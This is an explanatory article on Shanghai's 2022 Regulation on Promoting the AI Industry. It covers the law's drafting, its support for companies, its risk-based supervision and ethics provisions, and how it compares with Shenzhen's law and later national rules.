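# Shanghai's 2022 Regulation on Promoting the AI Industry: provisions and implementation

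## What is Shanghai's 2022 AI regulation, and what does it promote?

Shanghai's Regulation on Promoting the AI Industry (上海市人大常委会, *上海市促进人工智能产业发展条例*, 2022; "the Regulation") is a city law of 72 articles. The Standing Committee of the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress, which legislates for the city between the full congress's yearly sessions, adopted it on 22 September 2022, and it took effect on 1 October. Most of it covers how the city will help companies that develop or use AI get computing time, data, money and a first customer. The city government's website files it under "policies that benefit businesses" (惠企政策). Seven articles near the end cover risk-based supervision, ethics and prohibited conduct.

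The Regulation is a local regulation (地方性法规), a law passed by a provincial or city people's congress or its standing committee. Local regulations rank below national laws and the administrative regulations of the State Council, China's central government, and may not contradict either. They rank above the rules that a city government issues on its own authority. Shanghai has the rank of a province, so *继续推进马桥人工智能试验区产城共生家园的环境建设*, a paper from the city's Minhang district, calls the Regulation a "provincial-level local regulation".

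The Regulation's rank limits what it can contain. China's Legislation Law reserves certain matters for the national legislature, including crimes and the basic tax system, so Shanghai could not have created an AI offence or cut a tax rate for AI firms. The Regulation leaves such matters to national rules. Companies may claim an extra tax deduction on AI research spending, but "according to the provisions of the State" (Article 31), and the city helps makers of AI medical devices enter a national approval procedure (Article 45). A provincial-level legislature can still give orders to the city's departments and regulate local matters that national law does not cover. The Administrative Penalty Law also allows local regulations to set fines and any other administrative penalty short of restricting personal liberty or revoking a business licence, but Shanghai's legislators did not use that power.

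### How the city made it

Shanghai's economy and informatization commission, which runs the city's industrial policy, had been exploring AI legislation before 2021. On 27 December 2021 it issued a five-year plan for the AI industry, 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海市人工智能产业发展“十四五”规划* (2021). The commission listed several bottlenecks in the plan, including a shortage of original research, shallow use of AI in traditional industries, and insufficient laws, standards and supervision. To remedy the last of these, it proposed to push for local AI legislation and try out pilots and sandboxes, in which a regulator lets firms test new products under supervision and adapted rules.

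The same plan set a 2025 target of 400 billion yuan for the industry's size. The industry passed 637 billion yuan that year, according to 新华每日电讯's *九年之约，上海“日新日异”迈向“AI之城”* (2026), though that total does not measure how much the Regulation contributed.

The Regulation largely puts existing industrial policy into legal form, and whole passages come from the earlier plan. Articles 28 and 29, on attracting leading companies and having them open their operating systems, algorithm frameworks and data to others, follow the plan almost phrase by phrase, as do Articles 60 and 61, on sensors and data systems for running the city. Several of the institutions that the Regulation provides for also existed already. By the end of 2020, Shanghai had an expert committee on AI strategy and an AI investment fund, and had opened 58 "application scenarios" to AI suppliers. The legal form still has some value,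 because a department can replace its plan by issuing a notice, while only the people's congress or its standing committee can amend a local regulation.

Shanghai's municipal government added the AI law to its legislative work plan on 16 February 2022. Lu Weidong, director of the municipal justice bureau, explained at a press conference that the law would help the city become a centre of scientific and technological innovation with global influence, according to China Daily's *Shanghai unveils new legislation plan* (2022). China Daily counted 66 laws and regulations in the plan, while China Banking News counted 33 official items.

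Shanghai released a draft around the start of September, during its annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference, and accepted public comments until 13 September. The summary in MLex's *China's Shanghai issues draft measures for public consultation to boost AI industry* (2022) covers chips, software frameworks, robots, connected vehicles, drones and unmanned ships, as well as trials in the Pudong district, a regulatory sandbox and an ethics committee. All of these are in the final text, so the outline was settled before the consultation opened.

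Companies asked for changes to the draft when officials met them on 8 September at an AI and big-data park in Yangpu district. The city's evening paper, 新民晚报 (2022), recorded two of their requests. The draft supported bringing AI patent applications into a fast-track examination service, and one company wanted the service to cover any technology useful to the AI industry. Article 35 of the final text refers to "relevant" patent applications in the AI field, which is slightly looser than the phrase the paper quoted from the draft, and ties the service to existing national and city rules. It is unclear whether the company's request influenced the wording, but the company did not get everything it wanted. The other request was for a clause supporting private companies by name, so that industrial parks could offer them subsidies and tax rebates. The final law has no such clause. Article 33 names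 state-owned capital and, more vaguely, "social capital" (社会资本), the usual Chinese term for non-government money.

The Standing Committee adopted the Regulation at its 44th session, nine days after comments closed. *Shanghai municipal legislature rolls out regulation to promote AI industry development* (Xinhua, 2022) called it China's first provincial-level regulation on AI; Shenzhen, a city of lower administrative rank, had published its own law earlier that month. On the day of the vote, *人工智能发展须守“行为底线”* (姚, 2022) led with safety and printed the full list of prohibited acts. In *Shanghai heads for AI high ground* (Wang, 2022), however, Yan Rui, the Standing Committee's director of legal affairs, said the aim was to promote the industry, with an emphasis on innovation and guidance for future development. Yan also called the Regulation the city's second local law on the digital economy and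 tied it to Shanghai's wider digital transformation. A city website published the full text, *Shanghai Regulations on Promoting the Development of the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (Shanghai People's Congress, 2022), on 27 September, four days before the Regulation took effect.

### Chapters, definitions and departments

The number of articles in each chapter supports Yan's view. After twelve general articles, Chapter II (Articles 13 to 26) covers computing power, algorithms, data and research. Chapter III (27 to 45) covers the industry itself, including funding, staff and favoured products such as chips and robots. Chapter IV (46 to 63) covers the use of AI in business, daily life and city administration. Those three chapters contain 51 of the 72 articles. Chapter V, on governance and security, has seven, and Chapter VI has two closing provisions.

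Article 2 defines artificial intelligence as the theories, methods, technologies and application systems that use computers, or machines under computer control, to simulate and extend human intelligence. Such systems perceive their environment, acquire knowledge and use it to get the best result. Article 71 ties the technology to the State Council's development plan for "new generation" AI and gives an open-ended list of examples, including machine learning, natural language processing, computer vision, biometric recognition and virtual reality. Shanghai adopted the regulation two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and neither article mentions generative AI or large language models, but machine learning and natural language processing cover both.

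The definition of "AI industry" is wider still, covering hardware, software and integration services, as well as any related sector that grows by applying AI in the economy, daily life or city administration. A hospital-software company or a logistics firm that adopts image recognition could plausibly qualify. This breadth causes few problems in a law that mostly offers support, because the city can narrow eligibility for each benefit, but it matters more in Chapter V, where the same definitions determine whose products face supervision.

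Under Article 5, the municipal government leads and has a development plan drawn up, districts carry out the work in their own areas, and townships and neighbourhood offices use AI in local services. Article 6 puts the economy and informatization commission in charge of the industry. The development and reform department coordinates large projects and infrastructure. The science and technology department supports research and shares responsibility for "technology governance". The market regulator handles standards, testing and product quality, and the internet regulator handles network security and online content. Article 7 adds the committee of outside experts that advises on strategy.

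So the lead department is the one responsible for growing the industry. It still had that job in October 2026, when it issued an action plan on AI in industrial services for 2027 and 2028 (每日经济新闻, *上海：鼓励研发设计企业深化人工智能技术应用*, 2026). Under Article 9, the commission is also to explore a "negative list" of things that AI researchers and companies may not do. A different regulator handles internet matters, including online content.

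### What a company can get out of it

Training an AI model takes large numbers of specialised chips, which few young companies can afford. Under Article 13, the commission must work with two other departments to write rules for supplying public computing power, develop a public platform, and ensure that small and medium-sized firms get access on broadly affordable terms. It can also give out computing time as a reward. The article sets no price, quota or eligibility test, so what a start-up receives depends on the rules that officials write later.

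Article 18 makes similar provisions for data. The city is to keep an updated list of public data open to outside users, and to release data in fields such as health and self-driving by category and level of sensitivity. Companies may apply for data alone or jointly, and small firms and individual developers are to have fair use of open data. Companies may also exploit the data their own AI products generate, and sell data products through the Shanghai Data Exchange.

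The regulation provides for several kinds of financial support. Article 31 has the city and district finance departments give special support to the first production run of an AI chip, the first unit of a major piece of equipment, and the first version of a software product. At these stages a firm has spent heavily and has no sales yet. A district may add its own money to a city grant, and the finance departments are to explore subsidising interest on loans. Under Article 33, government investment funds, including one for AI, are to concentrate on early-stage projects and fast-growing start-ups, and the regulator of state-owned assets is to adapt its supervision to AI investments. City departments are to support qualified companies in listing on the Science and Technology Innovation Board, the Shanghai stock exchange's market for technology firms.

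The Regulation goes furthest in helping start-ups find a first customer, which matters more to many of them than a grant. The commission draws up a list of demonstration applications. Under Article 46, government departments, public institutions and state-owned enterprises must take the lead in implementing this list and in buying safe, reliable AI products. Government purchases above a certain value normally go to open tender, but Article 47 lets purchasers use another method for innovative products "upon approval according to law". National procurement rules therefore still apply. A separate catalogue of recommended innovative products helps small suppliers get noticed.

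Suppliers also need somewhere to prove that their products work. Shanghai uses the term "application scenario" for a real task, in a place such as a hospital ward or a port, that the operator lets AI companies try to solve. Article 48 requires the commission to regularly collect and publish these scenarios along with model solutions, and to provide test environments in real settings. The commission was already collecting scenarios before the regulation existed. In a notice of 19 July 2022, 上海市经济和信息化委员会 (2022) asked organisations for scenarios, especially for service robots and digital twins (working computer models of physical places), to present at that year's conference and then open to AI firms in China and abroad.

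Article 50 is devoted to Pudong, the large district east of the Huangpu river. Pudong is to run trials of new rules for AI, with more room for commercial driverless vehicles, AI medical devices, AI-assisted drug research, drones and unmanned ships. It is also to explore ways to value computing power, models and datasets. A young AI company often owns little else, so an accepted valuation would help lenders and investors decide whether to fund it.

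The regulation also offers smaller benefits. Priority projects can get favourable land-use treatment and come first for energy quotas and grid connections (Article 32). Specialists with scarce skills get help with residence permits, housing and their children's schooling (Article 34).

### Shall, encourage, explore

How much a company can count on a provision depends on the verb in the Chinese text. 上海市人大常委会's *上海市促进人工智能产业发展条例* (2022) uses 应当, "shall", for a duty. Article 13 uses it to require the commission to "formulate procedures for the supply of public computing resources", in the official English of Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Promoting the Development of the Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The commission would be in breach of the law if it never wrote these procedures.

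The word 鼓励 ("encourage") does not create such a duty. Under Article 16, the city encourages companies whose algorithms affect the public interest to submit evaluation reports and explain in plain terms how the algorithms work, but a company that declines does not violate the regulation. 支持 ("support") has much the same effect unless the sentence names a department and puts 应当 before the verb. 可以 ("may") gives permission, as it does to the purchasers in Article 47.

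探索 ("explore") is the vaguest of these words. Article 65 says the municipal government and its departments are to "explore tier-based governance and sandbox regulation". The sentence opens with 应当 ("shall"), so they have to try something, but they don't have to produce a working sandbox, and there is no deadline. The provision on asset valuation in Pudong has the same form.

Translation blurs these differences. Article 9 in Chinese states that the city encourages innovation in AI, but the official English translation uses "shall encourage", which looks like an obligation. *Regulations for the Promotion of the Development of the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses "encourages" in Article 9 but adds a "shall" in Article 10 that is not in the Chinese. A count of duties based on either English version will therefore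 be too high.

The duties that the promotional chapters do impose fall mostly on government departments. If a small firm asks for public computing time and gets none, the Regulation provides no appeal procedure and sets no amount that the city owes the firm.

The Regulation also has no chapter on legal liability (法律责任), which in a Chinese statute normally sets the penalty for each breach. It sets no fines for officials or companies. A company that commits one of the prohibited acts in Chapter V can still be punished, but the penalty would have to come from another law, such as one on personal information, consumer protection or competition. The 72 articles mention administrative penalties only once, in Article 65, which allows departments to list minor violations that they will not punish.

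## How does it supervise AI by risk, and what does it say about ethics?

The rules on risk are in Article 65. Its opening paragraph requires the municipal government and its departments to make, amend or repeal regulatory rules and standards as AI changes. They must also "explore" a regulatory sandbox and graded governance (分级治理), under which riskier products face stricter supervision. The paragraph's stated aims for these measures are to stimulate innovation and widen the room for AI to develop, and do not include protecting users.

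Article 65 mentions sandbox supervision (沙盒监管) but gives no further detail. *全球人工智能治理的立法观察* (Sun Jin and Paziliya Yusufu, 2026) explains what a working sandbox needs. Before admitting a company, the regulator weighs how new the product is, what the public would gain and how the company plans to contain the risks. It then monitors the trial and either clears the product for the market or sends it back for more work. Because of the Regulation's rank, any sandbox Shanghai sets up on its own can relax the city's rules for a trial but cannot waive national ones.

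### The two tracks

The article's second paragraph divides AI products and services into two tracks, and it does so without the word "explore". High-risk ones face list-based management (清单式管理), under which a product on the list must pass a compliance review. Medium- and low-risk ones share the other track, prior disclosure and later control (事前披露和事后控制), under which the company discloses first and officials step in afterwards if they need to. The stated purpose of this lighter track is to let companies try things early.

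The compliance review follows the principles of "necessity, legitimacy and controllability", in the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress translation. The article doesn't define them. On a natural reading, reviewers would ask whether the task needs this kind of AI, whether its purpose and methods are proper, and whether people can correct or stop it. The CSET translation renders the second principle, 正当, as "appropriateness", which sounds looser than "legitimacy". The Chinese list ends with 等 ("and so on"), so reviewers could apply further principles. Both English versions omit this word.

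The Chinese sentence on high-risk products has no grammatical subject, so it doesn't identify who draws up the list or who carries out the review. CSET's translators added "the municipality". The article also doesn't define high risk, set a time limit for reviews, or state whether a company may sell its product while waiting for one. It doesn't specify what companies on the lighter track must disclose, or whether they disclose it to officials, customers or the public.

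Article 65 leaves all of this to implementing measures that the municipal government is to issue separately, and it sets no deadline for those either. The two tracks are law, but they cannot operate without the measures, because companies would have no list to check and no office to apply to.

The European Union put much more of this into the law itself. Its 2024 AI Act has four levels of risk, as Peking University legal scholars Ling Bin and Ma Runyi describe in *家长式防控、守夜人看护与伴侣型监管* (2025). The Act bans some uses, such as social scoring by governments, and requires makers of high-risk systems to pass a conformity assessment and provide for human oversight before they sell. Shenzhen's law, also from 2022, at least requires low-risk products without a national or local standard to meet advanced international standards to qualify for early trials, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Legislation allows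 city to pilot AI products and services* (2022).

### An illustration: a hospital tool and a shopping chatbot

Suppose one Shanghai company makes software that marks suspected tumours on lung scans for hospital doctors, and another makes a chatbot that recommends goods in an online shop. What could each company learn about its duties by reading the Regulation?

The maker of the scan software would expect its product to be in the high-risk group. Article 66 lists life and health as a key area for risk assessment, and Sun and Yusufu describe Chinese regulation as more cautious about diagnostic AI than about AI that inspects factory goods. But neither puts the software on Shanghai's list. If it is on the list, the company knows that the software will be reviewed and knows three of the principles, but not which department to approach, what documents to bring, whether hospitals may use the software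 in the meantime, or what happens if it fails the review.

It is also unclear whether national approval as a medical device would count towards the city's review. The concrete duties for AI medical devices come from the national system. Ling and Ma note that the national health and drug regulators issued guidance on these devices in July 2021, including how to classify diagnostic software.

The chatbot's maker can be fairly confident of the lighter track, and needn't worry about whether its product is medium- or low-risk. It has to disclose something before launch, which might mean telling shoppers they are talking to a machine or giving officials a technical description of the model. "Later control" could be anything from a phone call to an order to withdraw the product. Article 67 is clearer, and bars the company from using algorithms for price discrimination or to defraud consumers. If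 the chatbot runs on a generative model, national rules issued in July 2023 are far more informative. They require lawful content, labels on AI-generated material, protection of personal data and steps to prevent discrimination.

Suppose the shop starts selling medicines, and customers ask the chatbot about doses. The chatbot is now riskier, but Article 65 has no rule for when a product moves to a different risk category, or for who is responsible for noticing that its risk has changed.

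### Why leave so much open?

Yan Rui of the Standing Committee explained the legislature's reasoning to reporters. Yan said AI was a new kind of business that was still taking shape, so it needed a flexible and tolerant environment with some room for trial and error. Finet (2022), a Hong Kong financial news site, reported the remark and added that the Regulation would reduce the consequences of mistakes.

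ChatGPT's release soon gave Yan's argument some support. It would have immediately made a list of high-risk products fixed in the Regulation itself out of date, whereas the government can revise its own measures quickly.

There is also a wider case for starting with loose local rules. In *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied self-driving cars and financial AI, and describe rules that begin as local pilots and grow into national standards. Ling and Ma similarly describe how several cities allowed trials of driverless taxis, and how Beijing passed a local law with safety requirements as the technology matured. But officials learn from a pilot only if companies take part on known terms and someone records the results. They can't learn from the two tracks in Article 65 until the implementing measures set those terms.

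Critics of Chinese AI law have mostly written about national rules. *人工智能立法:欧盟经验与中国路径* (Xu Wei and Zhang Limei, 2024) lists five faults in them, including unclear aims, unclear regulators and rigid methods. Article 65 is not rigid, but it does leave the regulators unclear. Xu and Zhang want rules that adjust to the setting while keeping a clear minimum standard of safety, and Shanghai's tracks set no such minimum. Ling and Ma, who are more favourable to the Chinese approach, think companies in China can move quickly because the rules are usually well defined and the red lines easy to find, but Article 65 does not give companies that clarity.

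Companies and officials at the consultation meeting in Yangpu both wanted governance to keep pace with development, 新民晚报 reported. The companies themselves had concerns about data protection.

### Leniency, lists and voluntary reports

The last paragraph of Article 65 allows city departments to draw up a list of minor violations that carry no penalty. Officials would respond to these with criticism, guidance or by summoning the company to discuss its conduct (约谈). AGORA's *Regulations for the Promotion of the Development of the AI Industry* (2022), an online copy of the CSET translation, calls this "a list of non-administrative penalties", which suggests alternative punishments, but the Chinese means a list of violations.

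The departments must draw up the list "in accordance with the law", which limits its scope. China's Administrative Penalty Law already exempts a minor violation from punishment if the offender promptly corrects it and it has done no harm, and it allows officials to waive the penalty for a first offender who has done little harm. AI companies could learn from a Shanghai list how officials will apply those rules, but the list could not excuse a serious breach.

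Weng Guanxing, a lawyer at the Shanghai firm Wintell & Co, defended the idea in Wang's China Daily article. Weng argued that research consists of constantly making mistakes and learning from them, and that tolerating minor errors in research and development is normal internationally. This is a good argument for laboratory research, but in the official translation the paragraph covers minor violations throughout "the AI development" process, which could include products already on sale. Mistakes in those products may harm customers, so a great deal depends on what the departments count as minor.

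Article 9 also requires the economy and informatization commission to explore a negative list of activities that are prohibited outright, unlike products on the high-risk list, which may go ahead after review. The negative list would mainly be a convenience, gathering existing bans that are scattered across many laws. The commission could not attach new fines to it, because under the Administrative Penalty Law a department's policy document cannot create penalties.

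Article 16, which encourages companies to report on algorithms that affect the public interest, is mainly about buying and selling algorithm models. A buyer can't easily see a model's faults, so the article directs the commission to guide industry bodies in compiling a catalogue of recommended models, and encourages companies or outside testers to evaluate them.

The commission is also to explore a filing system for models that have gone through testing, covering their datasets, design and training. Testing is optional, so a company that skips it would apparently stay out of the filing system too. National rules are stricter. Provisions issued in December 2021 require companies to register with the national internet regulator any algorithms that can influence public opinion.

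Such voluntary rules are flexible and quick to update, but they have limited force over anyone who ignores them, as Sun and Yusufu point out. In Shanghai, careful companies are the most likely to report, so officials may learn least about the models that most need checking.

### The ethics expert committee

Article 66 provides for an expert committee on AI ethics, with six duties:

- to organise the writing of ethics guidelines for AI;
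- to guide universities, research institutes, companies and industry bodies in research on AI ethics, and promote participation in debates and rule-making in China and abroad;
- to encourage AI companies to explore their own systems for managing ethics and safety;
- to assess the potential risks of AI in key areas such as life and health and public safety;
- to offer advice on ethics, including to government departments making decisions;
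- to educate the public about AI ethics and safety.

The fourth duty comes closest to regulation, but the committee can only advise. Article 66 doesn't let it veto products or impose sanctions. Companies don't have to give it documents, and departments don't have to follow its advice or explain why they didn't. The article also doesn't connect the committee's risk assessments to the compliance review in Article 65, even though both would presumably cover products such as diagnostic software.

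The official city committee's guidelines could still gain some indirect force. Article 69 requires employers who use AI to manage staff to comply with "ethical norms" as well as laws, and the guidelines would be an obvious place to look for those norms.

The Regulation is vague about who sits on the committee. Article 7 draws the members of the separate strategy committee from universities, research institutes, companies and other organisations, but Article 66 doesn't say where this committee's members come from or name a department to appoint them or run the meetings. Seven months before the Regulation passed, Ding Botao (2022) proposed a broader arrangement in *人工智能“上海高地”如何筑就*, an opinion piece in the newspaper Wenhui Daily. Ding wanted government, companies, researchers and the public to govern AI together, preventing its misuse without letting excessive caution slow the industry. Article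 66 provides for experts and gives the public a role only as the audience for ethics education.

On 3 April 2026, the industry ministry and nine other agencies issued national trial measures on ethics review for AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026). China's review system, which dates from 2023, makes institutions mainly responsible for reviewing their own work. A Shanghai hospital developing an AI tool would therefore look first to its own reviewers, regardless of the city committee's general view of such tools.

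### Prohibited acts and protected groups

Article 64 requires the relevant departments to conduct security inspections of AI applications and supervise them "in accordance with the law". The departments use their existing powers, and the article sets no schedule. It makes no exception for low-risk products, so the departments could inspect the shopping chatbot too.

Article 67 has the Regulation's firmest language for companies. Anyone developing or using AI must not:

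- provide products or services that endanger national security or public safety;
- provide ones that endanger users' persons or property, or infringe their privacy or rights over personal information;
- discriminate against users by ethnicity, race, sex, age, occupation or religious belief;
- use algorithms to harm consumers, for instance through price discrimination or fraud, or engage in monopolistic conduct or unfair competition;
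- use deep synthesis, the technology behind deepfakes, for anything the state prohibits;
- otherwise break the law or offend public order and good morals.

Penalties for these acts have to come from other laws, which exist for most of the list. *What to Know About China's New AI Regulations* (2023), a guide by the law firm Arnold & Porter, points to the national laws on personal information, cybersecurity and data security, each of which governs part of AI. A grave breach of the Personal Information Protection Law can cost a company up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover in fines. Competition and consumer law cover much of the fourth item.

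The deepfake clause depends entirely on national rules. National regulators issued dedicated provisions on deep synthesis in November 2022, two months after Shanghai's vote, and the clause incorporated them without needing to be amended.

The rules are weakest on discrimination against users. China had no general anti-discrimination statute in 2022, so a customer whom an algorithm treated worse because of age or occupation might have found that Shanghai's Regulation clearly banned this but that no law set an obvious penalty for it. The 2023 rules on generative AI narrowed this gap for generative services.

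Article 68 covers biometric identification, such as face or fingerprint recognition. Companies that provide it or supply the technology must have secure and controllable safeguards and a system for managing their algorithms. The article also requires the city's internet regulator and other departments to strengthen their supervision of biometric information. It does not require consent or restrict where anyone may scan faces. Those rules are national. The Personal Information Protection Law treats biometric data as sensitive, and measures of March 2025 require informed consent for face recognition and an alternative for people who refuse, as Ling and Ma report.

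Under Article 69, employers may use AI to help with discipline, work schedules, hiring and promotion, but they may not set discriminatory conditions and must protect workers' legal rights. The article doesn't require them to tell applicants that software screened their applications, or to have a person check the result. A rejected applicant would have to rely on national law. The Employment Promotion Law lets people sue over hiring discrimination, and the Personal Information Protection Law gives them a right to an explanation when an automated decision significantly affects them.

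Article 70 covers people whom automated services may shut out. Providers of "intelligent" public services must give full consideration to the needs of older and disabled people, women and minors, and set up alternatives where necessary. For example, a clinic that takes bookings through an app might keep a staffed desk or a telephone line. The city has more leverage here than over private companies because it runs or oversees many of these services and can order the change. The national law on barrier-free environments, in force since September 2023, provides a stronger basis for outside challenges because it lets prosecutors bring public-interest lawsuits.

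## Was it China's first local AI law, and how does it differ from Shenzhen's?

Shenzhen's law on promoting the AI industry came first. The standing committee of the city's people's congress passed it on 30 August 2022, 23 days before Shanghai's vote, and published it on 5 September, according to the official text, 深圳市人大常委会's *深圳经济特区人工智能产业促进条例* (2022). China Justice Observer's *Shenzhen to Issue China's First Local Regulations on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported that a draft was released for public comment on 14 July 2021. But Shanghai's law took effect earlier, on 1 October 2022, while Shenzhen's took effect on 1 November.

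Both cities' AI laws have been described as firsts. In an official explanation included in CSET's *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry in Shenzhen* (2022), Shenzhen's legislators described their law as China's first special legislation for the AI industry. South China Morning Post's *Shenzhen aims to be China's artificial intelligence hub* likewise called it the first local regulation dedicated to boosting AI. Xinhua described Shanghai's law more narrowly, as the first at provincial level, which is also correct because Shenzhen is a city within Guangdong province.

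*Shanghai regulation to help boost AI* (2022), a China Daily article republished by Asia News Network, goes further and calls the regulation China's first "at the provincial or municipality level". This is true only if "municipality" means one of the four cities, including Shanghai, directly under the central government. If it means any city, Shenzhen was first.

### Shenzhen's extra legal power

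Shenzhen is one of China's special economic zones, which the central government set up from 1980 to try out market reforms. In 1992 the national legislature authorised the city to pass special economic zone regulations (经济特区法规). These may adapt national laws and State Council regulations for use inside the zone, provided they respect the Constitution and the basic principles of those laws. Shanghai's is an ordinary local regulation, which may not adapt national rules in this way.

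The first article of each law shows the difference. Shenzhen's law is based on the "basic principles" of national laws and administrative regulations, while the Chinese text of Shanghai's law cites the laws and regulations themselves. CSET's translation of the Shenzhen law omits "basic principles", but AGORA's *Regulations of Shenzhen Special Economic Zone on Promoting the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022) includes the phrase.

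Shenzhen has used its special-zone power to depart from national rules on self-driving cars. National traffic law assumes that a car has a driver, but a separate Shenzhen law on connected vehicles, passed in June 2022, makes the owner or manager of a fully driverless car responsible for its traffic violations. Shenzhen's AI law is much more cautious, and none of its 73 articles expressly sets aside a national rule. According to the official explanation, Shenzhen chose special-zone legislation for the AI law because a central plan of October 2020 had asked the city to take the lead in new fields, including AI.

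Shanghai has a similar power, but only for Pudong. In June 2021 the national legislature authorised it to pass regulations that adapt national law there, and in November 2022 Shanghai used this power to allow driverless cars on Pudong's roads. The AI Regulation is an ordinary local regulation covering the whole city, so the trials that Article 50 provides for in Pudong have to stay within national rules unless Shanghai passes a separate Pudong regulation for them.

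### The two laws compared

| Point | Shanghai | Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Theories, methods, technologies and systems that simulate and extend human intelligence, with a list of examples (Articles 2, 71) | The simulation, extension or expansion of human intelligence by computer, with no list (Article 2) |
| Graded supervision | The government must "explore" it (Article 65) | The government must carry it out, according to risk, setting and reach (Articles 10, 66) |
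| High-risk products | A list and a compliance review | Assessment in advance and risk warnings |
| Medium- and low-risk products | Disclosure first, control afterwards | Disclosure first, tracking afterwards |
| Trial use | A sandbox to explore, and an optional list of minor violations without penalties (Article 65) | Trials of some low-risk products that have no national or local standard (Article 44) |
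| Ethics body | An expert committee that advises (Article 66) | A government committee that also supervises companies (Article 65) |
| Prohibited acts | Include discrimination by age or occupation, and monopolistic conduct (Article 67) | Include discrimination by nationality, and products that harm mental health (Article 72) |
| Penalties | None of its own | None of its own, but a reference to national laws that have them (Article 72) |

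The two laws' risk-based rules are nearly identical, and both are weakened by leaving the details to measures that each city government would issue separately, with no deadline. Shenzhen's "tracking" afterwards sounds milder than Shanghai's "control", but neither law defines its term.

Shenzhen's regulation requires more of companies in the meantime. Under Article 72, anyone who researches or applies AI must review a product's ethics and assess its possible harm to national interests, public safety, commercial order and individual rights. The maker of the lung-scan software would have to do this in Shenzhen even if the city never issued its detailed measures, while the equivalent review in Shanghai depends on a list. Shenzhen's Article 71 also requires companies to explain, in terms the public can understand, algorithms used in public decisions or in business that affects the public interest,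 while Shanghai only encourages such explanations.

However, the sentence on penalties in Article 72 covers only the prohibited acts listed in the paragraph before it, not these duties. A company that skipped the risk assessment would break Shenzhen's law, but the law sets no consequence for doing so.

Shenzhen's provision for trials is more specific than Shanghai's sandbox. It requires advanced international standards and excludes fields that involve national security, the public interest or people's physical safety. The shopping chatbot might qualify for a trial, but the scan software almost certainly would not.

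The ethics committees differ in powers and in who runs them. Shenzhen's is to "assess and supervise" how companies follow ethics rules and to study how data and algorithms affect employment. The city's industry department handles the committee's daily work, which gives it administrative support, although the department's main job is to develop the industry. Like Shanghai's committee, Shenzhen's has no stated power to punish anyone or block a product.

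Shenzhen's industry department must also publish a report in the first half of each year on how it carried out the previous year's AI plan (Article 62). Shanghai's Regulation has no such requirement, which makes it harder for outsiders to check what the city has done.

Shanghai's regulation goes further in other areas. It has separate articles on biometric identification and on AI in hiring and staff management, and Shenzhen's law has no equivalent of either. Another article covers alternatives for people who cannot use automated public services, while Shenzhen's law only supports products that serve children, older people and disabled people. Shanghai also requires officials to secure affordable computing power for small firms, while Shenzhen encourages universities and companies to share theirs.

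### What national rules leave for Shanghai

When Shanghai's legislators voted, China already had national rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since 1 March 2022. They cover the software that ranks search results, fills news feeds and assigns orders to delivery riders. Companies must let users switch off personalised recommendations, and may not use customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. The rules also contain the filing duty (备案) for algorithms that can sway public opinion. Regulators can fine a company up to 100,000 yuan if it refuses to correct a failure to file.

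Shanghai's ban on algorithmic price discrimination therefore repeated a national one. Article 16 calls for the city to explore a voluntary filing system, which could add to the national filing system only by covering models outside it.

National regulators then extended their rules to synthetic content and generative AI. The deep synthesis rules took effect on 10 January 2023 and require labels on synthetic content that could mislead the public. The interim measures on generative AI followed on 15 August 2023, according to *人工智能的法律探究* (2024) by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons (金杜律师事务所). Under these measures, a service that can sway public opinion must also go through a security assessment.

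On 15 July 2026, the national internet regulator announced that seven generative AI services running on phones, including Apple's, had completed filing, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a digest by the law firm Merits & Tree (植德律师事务所). A national enforcement campaign that began in April targeted unfiled models, poisoned training data and missing labels, among other problems. In its first phase, regulators took action against more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents.

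New national measures on human-like AI took effect on the same day in July. They forbid providers from deliberately blurring the line between person and machine or designing products to make users dependent on them, and they add special protection for minors and older people. Companion chatbot makers therefore have specific duties under national rules that Shanghai's Article 65 does not impose.

These rules don't automatically outrank Shanghai's regulation. The internet regulator and other ministries issued them as departmental rules, which the Legislation Law does not rank above local regulations. If the two conflict and it is unclear which applies, the State Council can decide in favour of the local regulation, but if it favours the departmental rule, it must ask the national legislature's standing committee to decide. Shanghai has largely avoided the problem by deferring to national rules,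 as it does on deepfakes.

The national trial measures of April 2026 (translated in full by Geopolitechs) settle several points about ethics review that the Regulation leaves open. An institution doing AI work that may pose ethical risks must set up its own ethics committee. The committee examines a project's data, algorithms, intended users and emergency plans, and normally decides within 30 days of accepting an application. It then rechecks approved projects, usually at least once a year. Two ministries are to publish a list of activities that need a second review by outside experts, and local authorities organise that review for most companies.

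National rules thus gave Shanghai's departments a role in reviewing high-risk AI work, with a procedure and time limits. The measures overlap only partly with Article 65 because they cover research and development, whereas the Regulation's list covers products and services. A city writing its own compliance review could still borrow much of the procedure.

China's amended national Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, also includes an article on AI. Under this article, the state supports research, training data and computing infrastructure, improves ethics rules, and strengthens risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article gives Shanghai's approach firm backing in national law, but it adds no definition of high risk and no specific duty for AI companies.

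A national standard may eventually supply the missing definition. On 15 July 2026, the cybersecurity standards committee released a draft on how to classify and grade the security of AI applications. Comments are open until September 2027, according to China Briefing (2026), so Shanghai cannot yet rely on a final version.

China still has no general AI law. The national planning agency said on 31 July 2026 that it would speed up work on one, according to Merits & Tree. At the session that closed on 6 November, the national legislature's standing committee passed laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and the Antarctic, but none on AI, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) shows. It did ratify the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai.

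The Regulation mostly adds promotion of the industry to these national rules, which don't oblige Shanghai's officials to find computing time for a start-up or collect application scenarios for it. Its supervision provisions add most for AI that companies use internally. The generative AI measures exempt tools that a company does not offer to the public in China, so a recruitment tool that a firm builds on a language model for its own use would fall outside them. Shanghai's Article 69 still forbids the firm to set discriminatory conditions when it uses the tool. National rules now account for nearly all the regulation of online services aimed at the public.

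### Later local laws

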